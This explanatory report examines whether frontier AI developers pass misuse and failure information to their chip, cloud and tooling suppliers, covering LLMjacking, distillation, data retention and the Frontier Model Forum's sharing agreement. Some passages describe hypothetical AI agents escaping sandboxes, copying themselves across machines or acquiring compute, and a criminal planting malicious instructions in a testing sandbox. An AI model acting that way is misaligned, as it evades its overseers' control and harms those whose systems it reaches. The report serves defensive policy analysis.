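# Do Frontier AI Developers Share Misuse and Failure Data with Their Compute and Tooling Suppliers?

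## The AI supply chain and the information that could travel up it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They buy or rent chips, data centres, training data and software from upstream suppliers, and sell access to their models to businesses and the public. By running a model for millions of people, a developer learns a good deal about how criminals use it and how it fails when nobody intends harm. Whether suppliers learn any of this, and whether they should, depends first on who they are and what they sell.

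### From chipmaker to user

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a public map of the industry from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company posts. They started from 36 model makers and, after filtering, had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links between them. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream.

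Nvidia, which designs the processors known as GPUs, sits near the top of the AI supply chain. Below it are cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which fill data centres with chips and rent out the capacity. Chipmakers and cloud companies are both compute providers. A developer may not own the machines it depends on. Herrera and Kahn (2026) note in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that cloud companies own the data centres and GPUs on which Anthropic's models run.

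Tooling providers sit alongside them in the supply chain. Scale AI, for example, has produced and labeled training data for OpenAI. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties to AI supply chains, describes a layer of firms that process data, fine-tune models, monitor them or help deploy them, and adds that the large cloud providers often sell these services too. The developer, such as OpenAI, comes next, followed by the deployer, a firm that uses the model in its own product. IBM became a deployer when it built OpenAI's models into IBM Consulting Advantage, its platform for delivering consulting work. The users, in this case IBM's consultants and their clients, come last.

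"Upstream" describes a relationship between two firms, so the same firm can be upstream in one deal and downstream in another. Cen and colleagues draw the industry as a network of arrows from giver to receiver, and point out that no firm in a closed loop of arrows is clearly upstream. Such loops exist. In Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Nvidia says in an endorsement that its teams use AI agents daily, and praises Anthropic's model, Claude, running on Nvidia's GB300 chips. If those agents use Claude, Nvidia is buying the use of a model that runs on chips it supplies.

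### Clouds that resell the model

Amazon is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it its primary cloud provider and training partner, and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to it up to 2036. Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers through its Bedrock service, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The definition still works because it depends on the transaction, so AWS is upstream when it rents chips to Anthropic and downstream when it sells Claude to a bank.

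The definition cannot settle who sees a misuser first, because that depends on the terms of sale, which change. In June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 had to accept a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed with AWS. AWS's current documentation, *Data retention*, lists that setting as a legacy option with no effect. AWS now keeps the prompts and outputs itself for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. The arrangement for OpenAI's models on Bedrock is similar. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS to hold traffic flagged by an automated classifier, without passing it to the model's maker, and to suspend customers who break the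 rules.

The other two big clouds handle abuse monitoring differently. Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic for this purpose. Microsoft tells customers of Foundry, its equivalent of Bedrock, that Anthropic runs the model and acts as data processor. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* confirms that this holds whether the machines belong to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or to Anthropic. Anthropic is therefore the first to notice a fraudster on Foundry, while Amazon is the first to notice one on Bedrock. Bedrock thus nearly reverses the usual picture, in which the developer knows about misuse and the supplier does not. AWS's documentation covers only customers' content, however, and leaves open whether AWS gives Anthropic a summary when it catches an abuser.

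### Suppliers that build rival models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models and make rival ones, according to Rijo's table of the overlaps, drawn from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and could "gain insight" into its operations that would inform their competitive strategies.

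A supplier is still upstream of a developer when the two compete, but the rivalry makes warnings riskier to share. If Anthropic told Google's cloud security team how attackers got around Claude's safeguards, it would be informing a competitor that would also like to know how those safeguards work. Sharing the same account with Nvidia would presumably worry Anthropic less, since on Rijo's reading of the filing, Nvidia has no frontier rival to Claude.

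Google DeepMind belongs to the same company as Google's chip and cloud businesses, so Google decides internally whether its cloud engineers hear about a failure of its own model, and outsiders are unlikely to be able to observe this. The question of sharing between firms therefore applies mostly to developers that buy from outside suppliers. Anthropic is one such developer, but its suppliers are changing. Around the end of September 2026, it began signing leases for its own data centres, though Forlini notes that partners will still secure the sites and power and manage the buildings.

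### Five kinds of information

"Misuse and failure data" covers several things with different audiences.

| Kind | What it is | Who tends to see it first | Supplier with the clearest use for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A defect or security flaw in the supplier's own product that the developer discovers in use | The developer | The component's maker |
| Threat indicator | A technical detail, such as an account, address or payment trace, that helps others recognise a malicious actor | Whoever manages the customer's account: the developer or a reselling cloud | Clouds, which may have the same actor as a customer |
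| Misuse case | An account of how someone used, or tried to use, a model to do harm | Whoever reviews prompts and outputs | Clouds that host or resell models; firms that build safety tests |
| Model failure | Harmful or unintended behaviour by the model itself, without a malicious user | The developer in testing; a deployer or user after release | Makers of testing, monitoring and containment software; the cloud, if the model acted on its machines |
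| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The developer, and often nobody else | The supplier whose product stopped the harm, or almost failed to |

Component faults are the easiest to picture. Suppose a long training run keeps producing arithmetic errors, and the developer's engineers trace them to one batch of processors. The developer badly wants the design corrected, and only the chipmaker can do that.

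Misuse differs from model failure in the user's intent. It is misuse when a user tricks an AI agent into breaking into a hospital's server, and model failure when the agent breaks in on its own while doing an innocent task. The cloud provider hosting the agent would see much the same network traffic in both cases, and would need the developer's logs to tell them apart.

Near misses can overlap with any of the other four categories, since a faulty chip that an engineer catches in time is also a near miss. They also leave the least evidence. Nobody outside the company is harmed, so no victims complain and no journalists get involved, and a supplier will usually hear of a near miss only if the developer chooses to mention it.

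### Sharing, reporting and response

A developer can pass such information on in more than one way, and these ways are often confused. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the three practices in its title. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge that runs in several directions, depends on trust and is usually voluntary. Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a defined event has happened, and is usually required by law or order. Incident response is the work of containing an ongoing incident and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead this work and call in outside help as needed.

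If an AI agent running on rented servers escapes its sandbox, the sealed software environment meant to hold it, the developer may respond, report and share information. It responds by calling the cloud provider that night to have the machines cut off, and reports by notifying a regulator before the legal deadline. It shares information when it explains to the sandbox's maker, two weeks later, how the agent got out, and this is the step that would help the maker build a better sandbox. A reporting law can work as intended without informing any supplier.

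The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs suit voluntary sharing better than mandatory reports, because broad reporting triggers would make serious cases harder to spot and firms less willing to share. Its members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in narrow triggers, though the concern about volume is reasonable. The Forum's list of parties to information sharing is more relevant to suppliers. It includes developers, researchers, governments and civil society but omits chipmakers and tool vendors, although Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft belong to the Forum as developers and take part in its voluntary sharing agreement of March 2025.

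### Who starts the exchange, and by what route

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) draws two further distinctions. The paper is about information passed down the chain to the makers of high-risk AI systems, whom Article 25 of the EU's AI Act obliges suppliers to assist, but the distinctions also apply to information passed up it.

In a push exchange, the holder of the information sends it unprompted, and in a pull exchange, the recipient asks for it. Schnurr recommends push where the recipient may not know that the information exists, and pull where the recipient has a specific need. By that test, either method can work for component faults, since a chipmaker that suspects a weak part can ask its big customers for error logs. Misuse cases and near misses depend almost entirely on push, because a cloud cannot ask about a fraud ring it has never heard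 of. Push requires the sender to keep a channel open to every recipient, which is hard for a cloud with thousands of customers but probably easy for a developer with a few dozen suppliers.

Information can travel up the supply chain directly or link by link. Nvidia's chips mostly reach Anthropic through cloud providers that own them. If Anthropic finds a fault in a chip, it can tell Nvidia directly, or tell the cloud provider and leave it to inform Nvidia. Schnurr prefers the link-by-link route for the AI Act because it follows existing contracts, whereas a firm cannot make an agreement with a distant supplier it cannot identify. This argument is somewhat weaker for information going up the chain, because a developer generally knows who made its chips. Someone at each extra link can also delay a message or remove the useful part, and here the link may be a cloud provider with a rival model.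 For very sensitive material, Schnurr suggests reporting to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would keep the details from a competitor.

### The case for sharing, in five premises

The case for sending more of this information up the chain runs as follows:

1. Developers hold information about misuse and failure that their suppliers lack.
2. Suppliers could act on it.
3. It does not reach them.
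4. Incentives alone will not change that.
5. Contracts or laws could.

All five premises must hold for the same information and the same supplier, which is a demanding condition. The first is plausible in general, since Schnurr observes that firms further down the chain know how a component behaves in its actual setting and in combination with others, while its supplier often does not. It looks doubtful for misuse on Bedrock. Component faults may satisfy the first two premises but fail the fourth, because a developer with a broken chip has every reason to tell the chipmaker. Threat indicators could be most useful to a cloud provider, but that is also the supplier with which a developer has the most to lose by sharing them.

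The third premise is the hardest to check. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and counted eighteen ties of supply, investment and hosting. Both sides named only four of these ties. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which names the tie in its filings, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. If a commitment that large can appear in only one side's filings, a monthly call between two security teams could easily go on for years without a public trace, so the absence of visible sharing is weak evidence that none takes place. The fifth premise requires more than a duty to disclose. A contract or statute would have to name the supplier as a recipient, because a duty to report only to a regulator would not affect whether the third premise is true.

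## What suppliers could do with misuse and failure data

The case for sharing depends on suppliers being able to act on what developers know. A supplier may be able to repair a component, warn other customers who use it, suspend an account, check who a customer is, connect one person's activity across several developers, preserve logs, or stop a computing task running on its machines. Few suppliers can do all seven, and some of these actions are of little use without information that only the developer has.

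### Repairs and warnings

Usually only the maker can fix a fault in a chip or in a sandbox sold as a closed product. A developer can often work around the fault, for instance by taking a bad batch of processors out of service, but this does not protect other buyers.

A supplier also knows who many of its customers are. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw its researchers had found in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, software that lets programs in isolated containers use Nvidia's GPUs. A program could exploit the flaw to break out of its container. In an Atlantic Council brief on securing cloud infrastructure for AI, Sara Ann Brackett (2026) notes that flaws in such popular software affect customers whichever cloud they use. If a developer had found the flaw first and protected only its own systems, other firms would have remained at risk. Telling Nvidia would have helped companies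 the developer had no way of contacting.

Cloud providers are less reliable at passing warnings on. According to the Atlantic Council, they do not disclose all the flaws in their services that require no action from customers, and there is no mechanism for spotting flaws that several providers share. If a developer reports a flaw to one provider, that provider may fix it while the same flaw remains at another.

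### Accounts, identities and logs

If a developer such as Anthropic bans a fraudster from its model, the same person may still be renting servers that host a phishing site or run a freely downloadable model. The cloud provider can cut off those servers by suspending the account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) rates account suspension as highly feasible, since providers control both the hardware and the software that grants access to it. When the evidence is weak, a provider can instead slow a workload down or hold it for review, because a mistaken suspension could take an honest business offline.

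A tip from a developer could also prompt a cloud provider to check a customer's identity more closely. Cloud providers already hold names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, though customers can fake much of this. If a developer reports linking a card to a fraud ring, the provider has a reason to ask the cardholder for company documents.

A cloud that resells several developers' models can look for the same payment card across the users of all those models, whereas each developer sees only its own customers. Google is both a cloud and a developer, and its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) already covers misuse of other firms' tools as well as Gemini. Developers can also find such matches without a cloud if they share information directly with each other, which the members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do.

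Logs are useful only if the request to keep them comes before they are deleted. AWS keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, so a warning in the sixth week after an incident would come too late to save them. Billing records probably last longer and can help investigators work out who was behind the incident.

### Compute providers as regulatory intermediaries

Heim and colleagues fit several of these powers into a larger proposal. They would make compute providers intermediaries between governments and frontier developers, much as banks help governments to police money laundering. Providers would have four roles:

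- As securers, they protect models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they log who uses how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their workloads match what they have declared.
- As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules.

Most of the information in this scheme goes from the provider to a regulator and concerns the developer's own conduct, which is quite different from a developer briefing its cloud provider on misuse. The proposal is still a good guide to what cloud providers can do, because Heim and colleagues worked out which tasks are feasible with the data that providers already collect. Power draw, network traffic and chip use are probably enough to tell large-scale training from other work, and billing records show roughly how much computing a customer has used. Providers do not normally inspect the customer's code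 and data, so although they can close an account, they cannot single out a model that is behaving dangerously.

Information from the developer could fill this gap. Suppose an AI agent is copying itself from machine to machine. The cloud provider's meters show thousands of similar processes, with nothing to distinguish the agent's. If the developer can say which machines are involved, the provider can switch them off. Usually the developer would shut down its own workload, so the provider's help matters mainly when the agent has got into someone else's account or the developer has lost control of its own account.

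### Customer identification, from proposal to rule

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had earlier proposed a narrower scheme, modelled on banks' customer checks. The government would set a threshold of total computing power, at first around the amount used to train GPT-4. Before a customer crossed it, the cloud provider would verify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, and ask what the computing was for. The provider would then watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers. Because cloud providers bill by the hour for each chip, they could apply the threshold without looking at anyone's data.

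The high threshold exempts small customers, but it also misses most misusers. Someone who uses an existing model to write scam messages is not training one, and Egan and Heim deliberately do not address running finished models. They do mention one kind of model failure that identity checks might catch, in which an AI system with no legitimate company behind it tries to acquire computing power for itself.

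Their history of the banking rules also suggests that firms may not use such powers unprompted. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

The United States has not adopted a general scheme of this kind for clouds. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers through a written identification programme. According to the National Law Review, the companies and their foreign resellers would also have had to report foreigners training large models that could assist cyberattacks. President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, although Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024)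 notes that it also rested on a 2021 order about cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and there is no sign that the department has completed it since.

Export controls have since become the main source of pressure on cloud providers to know their customers. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The law firm advises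 operators to review their customer checks, since they now need to know where a customer's ultimate parent company is based.

The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the licence requirement is meant to stop foreign firms from getting around chip controls by renting the chips remotely. The requirement therefore depends on a customer's nationality and scale, and a fraudster in Ohio who rents two GPUs does not trigger it.

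### Stolen credentials: a worked example

Criminals can also avoid identity checks by using someone else's account. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, describes attackers who use stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig dates the first documented cases to mid-2024.

The attack often starts with a valid password or access key, sometimes one that a programmer has left in public code. The thieves enter the victim's cloud account and switch on a model service, which in several cases the victim had never used. One attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts to avoid controls, and monitored the victim's charges on the billing page. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes another case, in which thieves made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under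 eight hours. Charges have passed $100,000 in a day, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026).

Many thieves resell the access. They pool stolen keys in gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pass on requests from paying customers. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs.

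A cloud provider and Anthropic might know different things about the same theft. Suppose thieves are using a bank's cloud account to run Claude, and the provider sends prompts to Anthropic for review. The provider sees a valid login, a model service starting up for the first time, service accounts appearing and disappearing, and a bill rising every hour. This could be theft, or the bank could be launching a chatbot. Checking the customer's identity does not help, because the bank is a genuine customer.

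Anthropic sees the prompts, which include phishing messages and look like the work of many unrelated people. It has seen the same wording from the accounts of two other companies, a retailer and a haulage company, so it suspects a common source. It cannot easily tell whether the three companies are culprits or victims, because it does not see the logins or know what each company normally does on the cloud.

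Together, the two sets of records suggest that one gateway is reselling access stolen from three companies. The cloud provider can then revoke the stolen keys without suspending the victims, and look for the same login addresses in accounts where the thieves have not yet run up a bill. Anthropic can block the gateway's traffic but not the victims' own. If the gateway also resells other developers' models, the cloud provider can check for stolen access to those models.

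For this to work, the companies need to exchange only account numbers, times, and a note that the same operator seems to be behind all three. On Bedrock, AWS could do much of it alone because it holds both the account records and the prompts, though it would still miss traffic that reaches Anthropic by other routes. Some protections require no sharing. Google recommends spending caps and stronger login checks, and a cap would have limited the bank's loss.

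### Objections and replies

Suppliers often cannot tell what a workload is doing. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but they doubt the result would hold in real data centres, where hardware and software vary more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator, and some customers would disguise their work. A message from the developer avoids this problem because the developer has already interpreted the activity. The cloud provider can compare a suspicious address with its own records, but it often has to trust the developer's claims about prompts it has never seen.

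Customers also pay clouds for confidentiality. Some clouds sell "confidential computing", which uses protected hardware to make it technically impossible for the provider to see customer data. Egan and Heim expect a strong industry backlash against rules that weaken privacy. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large companies, while privacy law mainly protects individuals. That argument works for training runs but much less well for misuse, since an internet address or payment trace may well identify a person. A better reply is that the cloud often needs only the threat indicator, as in the bank example, so the developer can keep the prompts.

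Chipmakers have a different problem because they lose most of their control over a chip when they sell it. Egan and Heim point out that a government cannot recall a chip once it has been exported, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a remote customer at any time. A chipmaker told about a fraud ring has no account to suspend, but it can still issue software fixes, improve the next design and refuse further sales. The November 2026 rule makes refusing sales more significant, because a chipmaker that learns whom a data centre serves may need a licence before it ships there again.

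Finally, a few large cloud providers would gain power over their rivals. Heim and colleagues accept that new duties could keep smaller firms from entering the market, and they worry that a provider with close ties to a developer might collude with it on false reports. Providers that build competing models could also be tempted to suspend a rival's customers on weak evidence. Heim and colleagues' suggested remedies include outside inspection, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers independent of their customers, all of which need a regulator. One argument for voluntary sharing is that providers can already suspend accounts under their own terms, and better information might make those suspensions more accurate. This argument is fairly convincing for threat indicators but weaker for detailed accounts of how a model's safeguards failed, which a provider rarely needs to close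 an account.

### Where the information would make a difference

The value of a message depends on both its content and its recipient.

| Kind of information | Chipmaker | Cloud | Tooling provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | **Yes.** It can correct the chip or its software and warn buyers | **Yes.** It can repair its own service or withdraw faulty machines | **Yes.** It can issue a fix and warn users |
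| Threat indicator | **Rarely.** It has no user account to suspend, but could refuse a sale | **Yes.** It can find the same actor elsewhere, suspend accounts and keep logs | **Sometimes.** It can act if it runs user accounts, as a model-hosting service does |
| Misuse case | **Rarely.** Most cases involve nothing a chip could prevent | **Sometimes.** It can improve its abuse checks if it hosts or resells models | **Sometimes.** Makers of safety tests and filters can add the method to their products |
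| Model failure | **Rarely.** It can help only if the hardware contributed | **Sometimes.** It can isolate machines if the model acted on its systems | **Often.** Makers of sandboxes and monitoring software can close the gap |
| Near miss | **Sometimes.** It can act if a chip fault nearly caused harm | **Sometimes.** It can strengthen a control that nearly failed | **Often.** It can learn which safeguard held and which did not |

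## What developers tell suppliers and other firms today

Frontier developers publish a good deal about misuse but much less about whom they warn. In one well-described case, a developer told a supplier about a fault in the supplier's own product. When developers say who received information about misuse, they mostly mention governments, other developers and online platforms. Some of those companies also sell the developer computing power, so a company that received a warning may not have received it as a supplier.

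The evidence comes in three grades. An exchange is "documented" if one of the parties has named both the recipient and the subject. The evidence is a "company statement" if a company says it shared information but does not name both. "No public evidence" means that the published account of a case gives no sign that the firm was told, though it may still have been told privately.

### A fault in Google's compiler

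In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced this to three overlapping bugs and published an account of them that September. According to InfoQ (2025), the first was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The second, a misconfiguration of servers that run on Google's AI chips (TPUs), corrupted some of Claude's output. The third involved XLA:TPU, the compiler that translates a model's code into instructions for those chips.

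Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which triggered an existing bug in the compiler. Anthropic first noticed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after matching users' complaints to the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

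Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which protected its own users whether or not anyone repaired the compiler. It also said it was working with Google's XLA:TPU compiler team on a repair, which would protect other companies whose code might trigger the same fault. This is a documented case of a developer sharing information with a supplier, since Anthropic named the recipient, the fault and the purpose.

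Developers report component faults to suppliers more readily than they share other kinds of information, partly because they want a repair. A report about a compiler also need not contain customers' prompts or explain how a model's safeguards work. The supplier takes much of the blame, so the report is less embarrassing for the developer. Anthropic may have had to show a competitor some of its code to demonstrate the fault, but it evidently thought getting a working compiler justified doing so. One of OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026 also led it to report to a product's maker, the software company JFrog.

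Developers have less incentive to tell a supplier about a mistake when it is their own. Google might have wanted to know how Anthropic, a large customer, misconfigured its TPU servers, because an automatic check could prevent other customers from making the same error. Anthropic had fixed the problem for itself once it reversed the change and added tests to its release process. Google could read about the mistake only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

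### Who hears about misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. Anthropic says that in each case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but it seldom names the partners.

The dating apps are an exception. Their operators ran more than 20 versions of an app in which Claude played about three-quarters of the matches available to users, while paid workers handled the video calls. The apps hid some of their features from app-store reviewers. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details about the publishers' identities and how the apps evaded review, and it told other AI developers how the operation had used their models.

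Google supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity, and the operation's back end ran on Google Cloud. However, Anthropic says the information it gave Google directly was for an app store. It put the Google Cloud address in a public list of technical indicators, where Google's cloud staff could find it like anyone else. This documented exchange is not evidence that Anthropic briefed Google as a supplier.

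Developers also warn each other about misuse. In one documented case, OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to misusing its service, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that mass-produced political posts in Kenya. The posts were written in batches of 50 to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Neither company was acting as the other's supplier.

In other cases, the attackers rented infrastructure that a cloud provider could have shut down. A hacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used ten AWS servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. The hacker also exposed the address of one of the servers. Anthropic says it engaged government authorities, industry partners and victims, but it does not name AWS, which would be an obvious partner to contact.

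A team in Russia rented a GPU server to train a model for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic says it banned the team's accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards. It also says that, in its weapons cases generally, it shared threat reports with public and private partners "as appropriate". Those partners could include the company that rented out the server, which may or may not also supply Anthropic.

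The evidence that a hosting company received a warning is stronger in a case involving virologists. A platform gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, by routing their requests through computers in the United States. Anthropic worked with unnamed partners to take down these relay networks. Taking them down would normally require help from whoever hosts or connects the machines, so at least one infrastructure company probably received threat indicators. The operator regained access within days.

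### Flaws and near misses that misuse brings to light

A developer that watches attackers can also learn about faults in products it may not use itself. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that had Claude search security software and network appliances for flaws around the clock. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. The group also used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product.

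The makers of those products would badly want the details. In its account of the case, Anthropic mentions bans and extra monitoring but does not say whether it told the makers, though its general statement about industry partners might cover them. Anthropic had less commercial reason to pursue a repair than it did with the compiler fault, which had harmed its own users, because these flaws mainly endangered other companies' customers.

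In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in the sandbox that an AI vendor used for automated testing. This exposed the keys stored there, including keys to several developers' models. The attacker tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. Anthropic published an outline of the method, which companies that build or run testing sandboxes could learn from. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic also warned those companies privately.

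Publishing a report also informs suppliers, including companies the developer would not think to contact. A cloud provider can compare the published addresses with its own customer records. But a case from December 2025 was published nine months later, by which time a cloud provider's copies of the prompts would probably be gone. Attackers also read these reports, so developers can't include everything. Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and some of the techniques in its biological cases, and it shared the details of how the dating apps fooled reviewers only with Apple and Google.

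OpenAI publishes similar reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, lists examples from February 2024 to October 2025 in its late 2025 index. In these reports, OpenAI identifies hostile groups, describes their tactics and counts the accounts it has banned. Suppliers can use these published details. The Kenyan case is firmer evidence of what OpenAI shares privately, but the recipient was a rival developer.

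### Indicators of model copying

Anthropic has been clearest about informing cloud providers when the misuse harms its own business, as unauthorized distillation does. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy a model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and relevant authorities.

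This is Anthropic's own account. Anthropic did not name the cloud providers, describe the indicators or say what the providers did with them. According to the company, the copiers bought access from proxy services, which spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms. One proxy service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic would probably want the cloud providers' help because a customer blocked only by Anthropic could keep using Claude through a cloud platform.

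The cloud providers therefore needed the indicators as sellers of Claude, which puts them downstream of Anthropic. The same indicators could also help their server rental businesses if a copier ran a proxy on those servers. Anthropic does not distinguish between these two roles in its statement. The statement is also weak evidence that cloud providers hear about ordinary fraud, because copying threatens Anthropic's revenue and may help its competitors. That gives Anthropic a strong reason of its own to enlist the providers, much as it had with the compiler.

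By September, Anthropic had detected further copying campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, accounted for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. This time Anthropic listed automated detection, identity checks and changes to how Claude presents its reasoning as defences, but no longer mentioned cloud providers. The omission could reflect a change in practice or just a different author. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about copying attempts.

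### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum's agreement is the most formal channel between frontier developers. It was announced on 28 March 2025 in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and every member firm had signed. It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from.
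- **Threats** of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, including information about the people responsible and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Stolen access keys and large-scale copying fit the second category. A scammer who pays for an account and asks for help with a sales script fits that category less well, because the access is authorised, and the harm is probably too small for the third. Most component faults also seem to fall outside the agreement. The compiler bug impaired Claude's intended functionality, but the Frontier Model Forum's only examples of flaws are attacks on models.

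Recipients may use the information for nine purposes. They may use it to improve threat detection, monitoring systems and defences against known attacks. They may also use it to plan for incidents, test models, do safety research, write internal safety guidance, make their own models safer and fix weaknesses in their own systems. All nine purposes concern safety or security, so a member may not use a rival's disclosure to build a more capable product.

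Six companies took part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run large clouds, and Amazon and Google design chips that Claude runs on. The pilot did not include a specialist chipmaker such as Nvidia, an independent cloud company or a tooling company. The Forum plans to add other frontier AI companies and explore sharing with governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools more widely, which might help tooling providers but would not tell them about particular incidents.

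The Forum's published summary limits the purposes for which a recipient may use information, but it does not mention members' cloud businesses. If Anthropic told Amazon's AI safety team about someone who was stealing access keys, the summary does not make clear whether that team could pass the name to the AWS staff who police customer accounts. Searching AWS for the thief would seem to count as threat detection, which is a permitted purpose. Suspending the thief's account fits the permitted purposes less clearly, because incident response covers planning in advance and fixing weaknesses applies to the recipient's own systems.

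It is also unclear whether the member is Google or only Google DeepMind. The Forum listed Google DeepMind as a participant in its May 2026 brief, but Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named Google in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June. If the agreement binds only the AI laboratory, passing a warning to Google Cloud could count as disclosure to an outsider, whereas an agreement that binds all of Google would already include the cloud business. The signed text or an internal Google rule might settle this.

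The Frontier Model Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. It gives no examples and does not say how many warnings members exchanged. The channel exists, but the public knows what members share through it only from company statements and Bloomberg's unnamed sources. No published evidence shows that a warning has reached a member's cloud staff.

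### When another company sells the model

AWS now sells Claude Fable 5 without sharing the prompts with the model's developer. In arrangements like this, the missing information may be what the cloud provider would tell the developer.

The virologists' platform shows how little a developer may see. To hide its users' work, the platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which does not store prompts or answers. Anthropic's automatic filter still blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. But the filter checks requests as they arrive, and investigators need stored records to connect them. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

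In 2024, draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute recommended that developers ask the companies distributing their models to monitor misuse and share relevant information with the developers. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, objected that this would often be impractical. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, so it represents both developers and companies that distribute their models.

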